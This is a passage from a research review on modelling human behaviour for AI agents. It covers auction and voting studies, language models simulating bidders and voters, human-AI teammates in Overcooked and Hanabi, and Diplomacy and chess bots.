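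Gali Noti and Noam Nisan had already run an experiment that could test the method on people, because it assigned participants their values. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) describes how 120 participants competed in groups of five for advertising positions. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. Participants changed their bids throughout and showed no sign of settling into an equilibrium, even when bidding their true value was always best.

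The regret-based estimates of people's values were at least as accurate as estimates that assumed an equilibrium. But the assumption of low regret held much better for some participants than others. In the second half of the session, participants with the highest values earned within 6% of what their best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest values earned less than half of what theirs would have. Participants with low values should have accepted the worst positions, but they kept overbidding to win better ones, so all the methods made large errors in estimating their values.

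Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so this difference came from people's position in the game, not from their ability. A human model fitted only to successful bidders could miss it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, a 2026 survey, reports that Nisan and Noti later refined the method and predicted people's behaviour better than classical models did in several experiments.

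### Forecasting the next bid

To forecast bids, researchers need to know how advertisers adjust as well as what they want. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, used two weeks of Bing data from thousands of advertisers. One of their learning models sets the next bid to

*b* + η × *u*′(*b*),

where *b* is the current bid, *u*′(*b*) is how fast the advertiser's profit would have risen with a slightly higher bid, and η controls the size of the adjustment. The advertiser therefore moves gradually towards bids that would recently have earned more. A best-response model instead jumps straight to the bid that would have earned the most in the previous hour.

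They compared these models with standard machine-learning methods that extend the pattern of past bids. In one test, the methods predicted the last 10% of each advertiser's record. In a harder test, the methods learned from night-time bids and predicted daytime bids, on days when an advertiser's daytime bids were clearly higher.

| Method | Average error, similar conditions | Average error, night to day |
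|---|---|---|
| Random forest using past bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Linear model using past bids | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| Gradual learning | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best response to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |

The two tests covered different lengths of time, so errors are comparable only within a column. Past bids were the best predictor while conditions stayed the same, but knowing what advertisers were trying to achieve helped more when conditions changed. An agent trained by behaviour cloning to copy people's bids under one set of rules may likewise predict their bids poorly under another.

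Part of the learning model's advantage came from information that the standard methods lacked, namely how many clicks different bids would have brought in recent hours and what they would have cost. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave a neural network the same information, it went from the worst result in the night-to-day test to nearly matching the learning model.

They also improved the learning model by assuming that advertisers value visibility as well as clicks, which reduced its median error from 9.3% to 7.8% in similar conditions. As with the other models, they tested it only as a predictor and never had it bid against anyone. Some of the advertisers it predicted may have been using software.

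### Language models as bidders

Language models can bid without any records of human bids to learn from. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models in seven auction formats. They told each model its value for the item, or its estimate of a common value, and instructed it to maximise expected profit. Each auction had three bidders, all run by the same language model.

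For each format, they measured the average gap between the bids and the theoretical ones, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. They rebuilt the human figures from statistics in published experiments, because the original bids were rarely available. Some of those experiments also had five or ten bidders instead of three. Small differences between people and models therefore mean little.

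| Average distance from the theoretical bid | People | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 59.5% | 54.1% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 30.2% |
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.1% | 24.1% | 27.6% | 38.2% | 0.1% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 30.9% | 27.2% | 40.6% | 32.3% | 14.8% |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 54.9% | 0.2% |

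GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did poorly in the same auction formats as people, but their errors were often in the opposite direction. In second-price auctions with private values, about 92% of people's incorrect bids were too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's were too low. A seller who used GPT-4o to forecast revenue would expect less than equilibrium theory predicts, although people would probably pay more than the theory predicts.

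GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five that reasons at length before answering, played almost exactly at equilibrium when values were private. This made it a better bidder than the others but useless for predicting human error in those auctions. More capable models also moved away from human play in the guessing game described earlier.

Shah and colleagues conclude that researchers can use language models to compare auction designs but not to predict how much people will bid. The effect of a change in wording gives some support for this. People bid their true value more often in a second-price auction when the instructions describe the bid as the price at which they would drop out of a rising-price auction. The same description helped GPT-4o and Claude, while Gemini had little room to improve. *Engineering Simplicity*, from September 2026, uses language-model bidders to compare many more ways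 of explaining an auction, such as decision trees or direct advice on strategy. Researchers need to test separately whether each explanation that helps a model also helps people.

In a simulated online marketplace, GPT-4o also tended to bid late when auctions had a fixed end, as eBay users do. It placed 63% of decisive bids in the last period of these auctions, but only 7% when late bids extended the auction. Unlike Nisan and Noti's participants, it did not learn noticeably from seeing the results of earlier auctions.

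The language models bid only against copies of themselves, so these tests don't show how people would respond to them. Among the auction studies here, only Ferraz and Houf's live all-pay auction had agents bid against people.

### Three ways to vote

In an election where the candidate with the most votes wins, a voter may have reason to vote for someone other than their favourite. Suppose a participant in a voting experiment receives $10 if Avery wins, $6 if Blake wins and $5 if Casey wins. A poll puts Avery on 14%, Blake on 38% and Casey on 48%.

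A sincere voter chooses Avery. A strategic voter considers only the cases where one vote would change the result. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the vote would decide between Blake and Casey, and a 1 in 10,000 chance for each pair that includes Avery. Voting for Blake gains $1 in the first case but loses $4 if it takes a win from Avery, so it is worth 0.01 × 1 − 0.0001 × 4 = $0.0096. Voting for Avery is worth 0.0001 × (4 + 5) = $0.0009, so the strategic voter chooses Blake.

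Someone who finds this calculation too difficult might weigh how much they like each candidate against the candidate's popularity. A simple version multiplies the payoff by the poll share, which gives 1.40 for Avery, 2.28 for Blake and 2.40 for Casey. This voter chooses Casey, even though Casey is their least preferred candidate and already leads the poll.

A forecaster who believed that people used this heuristic would predict a vote for Casey, but an agent voting on the participant's behalf should still choose Blake. As in the first-price auction, an accurate model of people helps forecast the result, although copying their choices can leave the person the agent represents worse off.

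### How people vote after seeing a poll

Voting experiments pay participants according to who wins, so researchers know which vote would be sincere. Tal, Meir and Gal's *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting* (2015) used two such games. In one, a single participant voted after seeing a large poll. In the other, several participants voted together and could change their votes during the game, as members of a small committee might.

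Tal and colleagues identified at least three groups of voters, two of which did not vote strategically at all. Members of the largest group usually voted strategically when doing so would immediately improve their payoff, and otherwise chose an obvious default. A model that treats all voters as sincere, or all as strategic, will therefore be wrong about many of them even if it predicts the winner.

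*Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz, Meir and Gal, 2019) compared several models on data from hundreds of people. Some models maximised expected payoff, like the strategic voter described above, and others used simpler rules. The paper also proposed a heuristic that balances a candidate's popularity in the poll against the candidate's value to the voter. This heuristic predicted people's votes significantly better than the other models in the literature, and almost as well as a machine-learning method that used much more information.

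This is good evidence about votes in a simple game with known payoffs. Real voters may care about expressing support for a candidate or punishing a party, and they see many polls rather than one. Both studies used their models to describe or predict votes, not to cast votes alongside people.

In *Social Rankings in Human-Computer Committees*, from 2013, Bitan, Gal and colleagues had hundreds of people vote repeatedly with other people and with computer agents. Each voter submitted a ranking of the candidates, and the system chose the overall ranking that disagreed least with the submitted ones. People gradually moved away from sincere voting and relied on shortcuts such as repeating their previous vote. An agent built to get good results for itself by choosing best responses did better than the people. Its success supports responding to people rather than copying them, at least where voters'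 interests differ.

### Language models as voters

A language model can simulate a particular voter if the prompt describes that person. The best-known early test is *Out of One, Many*, which Argyle, Busby and colleagues published in 2023. They gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions based on real respondents to a large American election survey, with details such as age, race, ideology and party. They compared the model's choices with the votes these people reported casting in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020.

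The simulated votes agreed closely with the reported ones, including for 2020, which came after GPT-3's training data ended. But the descriptions made many of the votes easy to predict, because most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate. A rule based only on party would also have done well. The simulation was less reliable for independents, whose votes are harder to predict.

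A model that correctly predicts the overall result of an election may still predict individual votes poorly. Suppose an electorate has two groups of equal size. In one, 60% support the left-wing candidate, and in the other, 40% do. A model that gives everyone the most likely vote for their group will correctly predict a 50–50 result. But it will get 40% of individual votes wrong and make each group look unanimous. Drawing votes from the correct probabilities, as with chess moves, would keep each group divided.

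Language models' answers tend to vary less than people's. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate political and social groups as real survey respondents would. Its ratings were close to the human ones on average but less spread out, and the relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions were often wrong. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to repeat a forecast.

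Predictions outside the United States have been worse. *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on the 2017 German election. The model overestimated support for the Greens and the Left. It predicted the votes of typical party supporters fairly well but missed much of what influenced other voters. Germany has several sizeable parties, so knowing someone's background narrows down their vote less than it does in a two-party contest.

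The same researchers and Bolei Ma then used GPT-4 Turbo to forecast the 2024 European Parliament elections and compared its totals with the official results. Their paper, *United in Diversity?*, reports that the forecasts largely failed and that accuracy varied between countries and languages. The forecasts were more accurate when the prompts included people's political attitudes. But a campaign or pollster would normally have to survey people to learn those attitudes, and could use the same survey to ask how they planned to vote.

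All of these models are more than two years old, so the tests can't settle how well current ones would do. The tests also measure only prediction. None of these studies put agents designed to vote like people into an election with human voters, so they offer no evidence on whether such agents would make good partners or whether people would accept them.

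## Laboratory experiments: people paired with artificial teammates

Most experiments that test artificial agents as partners for people use cooperative games, in which the person and the agent share one score.

### Overcooked and the agent trained with a clone

In the simplified Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built, two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. The game has five kitchens, which cause different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks keep getting in each other's way. Another is a ring, where they block each other unless they both move in the same direction. In a third, a wall separates the cooks, and neither can finish a soup alone.

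The researchers recorded pairs of people playing 12 to 17 games in each kitchen, split the records in half and trained a behaviour clone on each half. One clone served as a training partner. The other stood in for people in the tests, so no agent could do well just by memorising its training partner's quirks. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

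The experiments included self-play agents, the clone itself, an agent trained with the clone as its partner, and agents from a population of three that had trained together. In most kitchens, the agent trained with the clone needed some self-play first, because otherwise it never learned to cook properly and left the work to the clone.

Of the three kinds of agent paired with the simulated person, the one trained with the clone did best, the clone itself usually came second, and those trained only with other agents did worst, although they scored extremely well with copies of themselves. An agent trained with the simulated person itself did even better, so a more accurate human model would have helped.

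Carroll and colleagues also tried agents that plan ahead instead of learning by trial and error. A planner that knew exactly how the simulated person would act did well. One that used the other clone to predict the person's actions often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. A best response can therefore fail badly when its human model is slightly wrong.

They then paired each of 60 people with one of three agents, leaving out the clone, to play all five kitchens. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01 against self-play and below 0.01 against the population).

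That analysis leaves out 41 recordings, including many in which participants, who knew they were playing with an AI, seemed more interested in obstructing it than in cooking. With all 41 included, the advantage over self-play just misses significance (*p* = 0.06).

The full ranking therefore holds only for simulated partners. Carroll and colleagues argue that the clone would also have scored lower than the agent trained with it when paired with people, because in some kitchens a person and that agent outscored two people playing together, and imitators rarely do better than the people they imitate. The argument is reasonable but indirect, and it covers only those kitchens.

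The researchers' observations suggest why self-play did badly. In the ring, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go in one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the clone tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions, but took the shortest path when fetching soup.

People also learned to work around the self-play agents, for example by keeping out of the one path an agent always used to deliver soup. The simulated person couldn't adapt this way, which may be why the gap between the agents was smaller with real people.

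Training with a clone may instead have succeeded because clones play erratically, which makes the agent cope with many more situations. If so, it may not matter whether the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because training in a population had not helped, but their population had only three members.

### Varied partners instead of human records

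Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that training with a variety of artificial partners can do much to prepare an agent to work with people. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, 32 agents first learn separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. The researchers keep three snapshots of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. A new agent then trains with all 96 snapshots, which no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

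The different starting points produce partners with different conventions, and the snapshots provide different levels of skill. In the corridor from the theory section, two people who both keep left earn 1 point, two who both keep right earn 1.2, and a collision earns nothing. A self-play agent always goes right, so it scores 0 over ten meetings with someone who always keeps left. If another agent trains with a pool in which half the partners always go left and half always go right, its best strategy is to go right the first time and then copy its partner's last move. With the person who keeps left, it collides once and then earns 9 points in the other nine meetings. An agent that had learned from human data which side people use would earn 10.

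Training with partners of varied skill was essential. When the agent played with a clone of human players, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained just with the finished versions of its partners. When it played with untrained partners, the average was 8.6 soups with the varied training and 1.0 without it. An agent trained only with experts never has to learn what to do when its partner does nothing. Adding more training partners helped up to a point. The average with the clone rose from 8.4 soups with four training partners to 10.6 with 32, but reached only 10.8 with 128.

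In the experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with an agent trained with a human clone, a self-play agent or an agent from a population that had trained together (*p* < 0.001 in each case). Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all three, though only narrowly to the agent trained with the clone (*p* = 0.047).

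An agent can therefore become a good partner for people without any human data, at least in this game. The result doesn't show that human data is useless, because the clone was trained on less of it than in the original study (12,000 steps of play per kitchen instead of 18,000), and the agent that learned from human data trained with a single clone while its rival trained with 96 different partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by training an agent with several different clones.

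The Fictitious Co-Play agent also resembled people in one way without being trained to. In kitchens with two pots, it and the human players used both almost equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one. Strouse and colleagues think this balanced use contributed to its success, because an agent that sticks to one pot can't adjust when its partner fills the other.

The partners in such a pool differ in habits and skill, but they all pursue the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of the problem this can cause. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a person who dislikes onions might gather only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent still added onions to the pot, which produced mixed soups that matched no order. The paper proposes including training partners with a range of preferences, even ones that lower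 the score.

A pool of training partners can also be built to follow deliberately different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, an agent trained with such a pool, and three other agents with 25 people in the ring kitchen. Only CoMeDi scored significantly higher with these people than an expert human partner did (*p* = 0.045).

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, keep the varied pool but change how the agent uses what it learns from it. Their agent, IAD, has two levels. The upper level tracks the partner's play and picks one of five or six "skills", and the lower level chooses moves to suit that skill. In training, the lower level earns an extra reward for making the skills distinct, measured by the KL divergence between its moves under one skill and its average moves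 under all of them. This discourages the agent from playing the same way with every partner.

In the final test, 24 people each played one session with IAD and one with HiPT, an earlier agent with a similar two-level design.

| Kitchen | Average score with HiPT | Average score with IAD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 80 | 118 | 47.5% |
| Two rooms with different advantages | 136 | 198 | 45.6% |
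| Ring | 46 | 60 | 30.4% |
| Circuit with a central counter | 40 | 63 | 57.5% |
| Cooks separated by a wall | 20 | 35 | 75.0% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the gain as 22% to 47%, but their averages work out to a gain of 30% to 75%. They report no margins of error for these scores. To keep the sessions short, they also didn't test Fictitious Co-Play with people, although it had beaten HiPT in all five kitchens when the partner was a clone of human players. The experiment therefore doesn't show that IAD is a better partner for people than Fictitious Co-Play, which is a simpler method.

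### Hanabi: start from a copy, then depart from it

Hanabi depends much more on conventions than Overcooked does, because a hint often means more than its literal content. People who haven't agreed on conventions beforehand find the game difficult. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on one Hanabi site averaged 17 points out of 25, and that the best average for a rule-based agent playing with people was 15.

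In *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*, Kantack, Cohen and colleagues (2021) at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory started from almost the same idea as Jung and Hoey. They designed a Hanabi agent to play as people do, believing that this would make it a good partner for them. The agent scores each possible action on twelve factors that players had said they consider, such as the chance that the action leads to a successful play, and takes the action with the highest weighted total.

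The team fitted the weights to 376 decisions by one of its own members, and the resulting copy matched 64.2% of them. They then used the copy as a training partner for another version of the agent, which learned weights that complemented it. For example, the copy neither favored nor avoided hints that singled out an unplayable card, while the complementary version strongly avoided them.

The complementary version scored higher with the copy than the copy did with itself. With people, it averaged the same score as a version tuned by self-play, but that comparison included only two very experienced players. In a separate competition, agents played with people from a pool of 21, and Kantack and colleagues report that their agent beat all previously published scores with human partners. All versions of the agent consider only factors that people consider, so even the one tuned by self-play may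 have been fairly easy for people to understand.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* used far more data, about 235,000 games from an online site. Its agent, piKL3, uses the KL penalty from the theory section in three steps. It first models people at different skill levels by combining a clone with search, with λ ranging from about 1 for strong players to about 10 for players close to the clone. It then learns a best response to these models, with a small penalty for moves people are unlikely to make. During a game, it also searches briefly before each move to avoid disasters in situations that never came up in training.

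In the first experiment, 56 volunteers each played with three partners they didn't know: a human expert, a plain best response to a clone, and piKL3. Random usernames and artificial delays hid which partners were machines.

| Volunteers | With a human expert | With best response to a clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
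| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All, including two newcomers (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

The paper concludes that piKL3 outperforms human experts as a partner for strangers. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the difference of 2.64 points is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two averages are treated as independent. Strikingly, though, human experts did no better overall than the machines. They were excellent partners for other experts, who knew the same conventions, but poor partners for beginners. An agent that perfectly copied expert players would presumably also be a poor partner for beginners.

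The difference between the two agents was much too small to show that the penalty helped. The researchers suspected the penalty would matter more with strong players, so they had experts play up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. This time the experts knew which agent they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and got perfect scores in 31.9% of games, compared with 21.21 points and 22.5% with the plain best response. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.097 for average points and 0.058 for perfect scores), so they are suggestive at best. Neither experiment included an agent that simply copied people.

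### Better partners that play less like people

A strong player can be a bad teammate for a weak one. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues studied this using two team versions of chess. In the first, one of two teammates is chosen at random before each turn to make the move. In the second, one teammate names a type of piece and the other chooses a move for a piece of that type.

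Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sacrifice gives a team a 90% chance of winning if the next move is right and a 20% chance otherwise, while a quieter move gives 80% whatever happens next. An ordinary engine prefers the sacrifice because it assumes that it will also make the next move. But if there is an even chance that the weaker teammate will make the next move, and that teammate finds the right one only 30% of the time, the sacrifice wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 65.5% of the time, so the quieter move is better.

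Hamade and colleagues built several chess agents that take a weaker teammate into account. Teams with these agents beat teams with a standard strong engine, even though the agents were worse than that engine at ordinary chess. No people took part. The weaker teammates were versions of Maia, a good model of amateur players, so we don't yet know whether the agents also suit human amateurs.

Some useful behaviour looks even less human. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) had 4,000 people play a colouring game in networks of 20 players. Everyone tried to choose a colour that differed from those of their neighbours, the players they were connected to. People could see only their neighbours, so a group could get stuck in an arrangement where nobody could reduce their own clashes by changing colour, even though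 a different arrangement would have removed all the clashes.

In some groups, bots took three of the 20 places. They usually picked the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours but sometimes picked one at random. When bots with a small amount of randomness occupied central positions, the median time to solve the puzzle fell by 55.6%. A random choice often makes things worse for the bot's neighbours at first, but it breaks up arrangements in which everyone is stuck. The randomness also changed how people played with one another, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' immediate neighbours. Bots that copied people more closely would probably have got stuck in the same places as people.

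This kind of noise helped in the colouring game because the group needed someone to accept a temporary loss. It is unlikely to help in every game. In Hanabi, playing a random card could lose the team a life, and in Overcooked, a random move would mostly waste time.

An agent can also learn from people without copying them by focusing on what separates their successes from their failures. Yang, Liu and colleagues did this with a simple road-crossing game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (2026). One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both adjust their speed as they approach the same spot. Players lose points for changing speed, and the first to get through earns 50. A collision erases both scores and deducts 100 points from the driver and 150 from the pedestrian.

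Ninety-six people played 3,456 of these crossings with each other. The researchers first gave five language models recorded situations from the games and asked what each would do. Three of the models were more likely than people to cause a collision but no more likely to get through first. Telling the models to prioritize safety made them avoid collisions but also give way too much.

Yang and colleagues then compared smooth crossings with hesitant ones and crashes, and found three differences:

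- In smooth crossings, it was clear early on who would go first. The researchers measured this by the entropy of the predicted outcome. If either player is equally likely to go first, the entropy is 1 bit, and if one has a 95% chance, it is 0.29 bits.
- One player claimed priority and the other gave way. Crossings went badly when both pushed ahead or both held back.
- The player with the better starting position or speed usually went first.

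The researchers turned these findings into instructions for the language models, then trained smaller models that were fast enough to play in real time. In the final test, with real people, the agent achieved a total score nearly four times that of the baseline strategy and 43% higher than that of two people playing together. A model trained to imitate all 3,456 crossings would also have learned from the hesitations and crashes. Selecting only what worked avoids this but requires a clear measure of success, which the game's scoring rules provided.

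### Which partners people prefer

A team's score doesn't measure whether the person would want to play with the agent again. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer. Other-Play learned through a form of self-play designed to prevent private conventions, and was the best agent at the time at cooperating with unfamiliar AI partners.

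The two agents' scores with people did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.709), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and felt that it understood them better. Experienced players were especially critical of Other-Play, while novices rated the two about equally. One participant complained that they gave Other-Play information about a card and it then threw the card away.

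Even the three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one short of the maximum, stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

SmartBot uses conventions that human players recognise, so they can work out what its hints mean. But it doesn't imitate people, so this result is not clear evidence for human-like play. The experiment also compared only two agents, so it can't separate the effect of these conventions from other differences between the agents. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this much harder.

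In a later study of more agents, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people played Hanabi with rule-based and learning agents. The team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than several measures taken without people, including how varied an agent's actions were and how well it played with other AI agents. Similarly, in the Overcooked experiment by Strouse and colleagues, people preferred the agent trained with a clone to the agent from a population (*p* = 0.003), even though they delivered about as many soups with each.

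When partners have different interests, a further question is whether the agent seems to care about the person's result. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied this in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, with 501 participants playing a game called Coins. Two players of different colours move around a room collecting coins in either colour. Under the original rules, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by taking every coin, but both do better if they leave each other's coins alone.

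The researchers trained some agents to maximize only their own score and others to keep the two players' scores even. They made half the agents of each kind clumsy by randomly replacing about half of their moves. In the first two experiments, about 200 people played with all four kinds of agent, rated how warm and competent each seemed, and said which they preferred.

People strongly preferred agents they had rated as warm, and these ratings predicted their preferences better than their own scores did. They were slightly less likely to prefer an agent the more competent it seemed. This may be partly because a clumsy selfish agent steals fewer coins than a skilful one, and participants did prefer the clumsy one. But the effect remained when the analysis accounted for people's scores, and McKee and colleagues do not settle on an explanation.

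Because people can state a preference without having to act on it, the third experiment gave 301 people a real choice. Each played one game with a single agent, then decided whether to play the next game with the same agent or alone. Each step up in rated warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent again by 2.1. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that would raise the chance of choosing the agent from 50% to 68%. Rated competence made no significant difference (*p* = 0.88).

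One participant wrote of feeling "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent, while another felt bad about taking points from a partner that had been "too nice". None of the agents had learned from human play. The considerate ones seemed warm because their training had rewarded them for taking the other player's score into account. An agent trained to imitate human Coins players would probably be considerate with some partners and selfish with others. Participants in these experiments could not choose such an agent as a partner.

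## Public play: human-like agents in online games

Many people in laboratory experiments have only just learned the game and play it because a researcher is paying them. Online, an agent can meet thousands of people who chose to play the game and who range from beginners to experts, but researchers usually have less control. Players often choose their own opponents, so a bot may attract people who already like that kind of bot, and they usually know that it is a bot. The Lichess rematch trial assigned opponents at random, but both of its bots imitated people. A Diplomacy tournament came close to keeping players from knowing they faced a bot by hiding which player was the machine.

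### Two hundred games with a hidden agent

Diplomacy's seven players fight over 34 supply centres. Each turn, all players secretly order their units to hold, move, support another unit or carry one across water, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can support another player's unit, which is the main way to propose an alliance when players cannot talk. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. If nobody does, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the leader holds 29% of the centres but scores 100/238, or 42%.

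Bakhtin and colleagues recruited 62 people from Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website to play 200 games without talking. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous. The players knew that one opponent was an AI, but the researchers hid which one because the players might otherwise have joined forces to eliminate it. The researchers also paid players by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion.

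Four agents played 50 games each. Two, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, were the DiL-piKL agents from the theory section, which differ in how strongly training tied the simulated players to human play. The other two were DORA, a self-play agent, and an approximate best response to cloned humans.

| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank among the 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|
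| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| Best response to cloned humans | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

Both Diplodocus agents scored nearly twice the 14.3% that an average player would get, and nobody who played more than two games had a higher average. But Diplodocus-High's four-point lead over the best-response agent is only about 0.7 standard errors, so it could easily be chance, although it agrees with the earlier test against other programs. The tournament also can't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, because the second-ranked player, a human, averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of six points.

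DORA's weakness is much clearer, since it finished 14 points, or 2.8 standard errors, behind Diplodocus-High. Knowing how people play evidently helped, but the tournament didn't establish how best to use that knowledge. No agent that simply imitated people took part, so the results don't directly show how well imitation works.

### Whom the experts would rather work with

Three Diplomacy experts then reviewed the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. Each expert received a different set of 28 games, seven from each agent. Two experts chose Diplodocus-Low as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, and the third chose Diplodocus-High for both. The third expert called Diplodocus-Low "very weak", while the other two thought it exceptional or very strong, so seven games may be too few to judge an agent by.

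One expert rated Diplodocus-High the most human-like agent ("a boring human, but a human nonetheless") but wanted to work with it least, because it seemed to be "very much in it for itself". The expert preferred Diplodocus-Low, partly because it was easy to predict what would make it change alliances.

The experts' criticisms of the other two agents suggest how an agent can misjudge people. The best response to cloned humans offered support to everyone at once, so nobody could tell which ally it favored, and it would still betray them when it had the chance. DORA attacked too many players at a time and seemed not to expect them to retaliate. It had trained against copies of itself, which had no reason to retaliate unless doing so improved their own results.

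### Language models at the Diplomacy board

Meta's 2022 agent Cicero plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing between turns. Its developers reported in *Science* that it scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an anonymous online league.

More recent tests of language models in Diplomacy have used other programs as opponents. *DipLLM* (2025) compares Cicero with a language model trained for Diplomacy, in games without negotiation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests general-purpose models in the full game. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.79). Without negotiation, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points (*p* = 0.021), perhaps because promises to other players no longer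 constrained it. These results don't show whether people would trust such models as allies, or whether the models would handle human promises and grudges any better than DORA did.

### Allie searches longer where people think longer

A chess program that picks human moves can still seem unlike a person if it answers a difficult position instantly or plays on when a person would resign. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a program called Allie on 91 million blitz games from Lichess to imitate when people pause and resign as well as which moves they choose. For each position, Allie predicts the next move, how many seconds a person would think and who will win.

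Allie treats resigning as one more possible move. It resigns when it assigns resigning a higher probability than any legal move and predicts an almost certain loss. In a test on human games, this rule picked out 86.4% of the positions where people resigned and only 0.1% of those where they played on. Allie's predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70, though they tended to be too short.

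Thinking time also determines how much Allie searches. The number of lines it explores before a move is

*N* = *c* × predicted thinking time in seconds, rounded down,

where the constant *c* makes the average 50 lines per move. If predicted times averaged four seconds, for example, *c* would be 12.5. An obvious recapture that takes a person one second would then get 12 lines, and a hard decision that takes 20 seconds would get 250. People tend to think longest when a choice is difficult, so this puts the calculation where it is most likely to change the move.

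Searching longer normally weakens the influence of human habits on the chosen move. Zhang and colleagues adjusted Allie's search formula to keep that influence constant, so that longer searches do not make its play less human-like.

### Even games from beginner to grandmaster

Zhang and colleagues put four versions of Allie and the original Maia on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against them over several weeks. The researchers grouped the players into 200-point rating bands, estimated each bot's performance rating against each band, and compared it with the average rating of the players in that band. A bot that always matched its opponents' strength would have a gap of zero between the two ratings.

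| Bot | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, search set by thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |
| Allie, equal search for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |

The stronger side can expect to score 57% with a rating gap of 49 points and 70% with a gap of 146. Most of the benefit of search came against strong players. Against players rated 1100, search made Allie slightly too strong, and the version without it was closer to their level.

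The fourth version of Allie used no search and always played the move it predicted a 2500-rated player would be most likely to make. Its performance rating against players of that strength was only 2260, which fits the earlier finding that agents imitating strong players play worse than those players.

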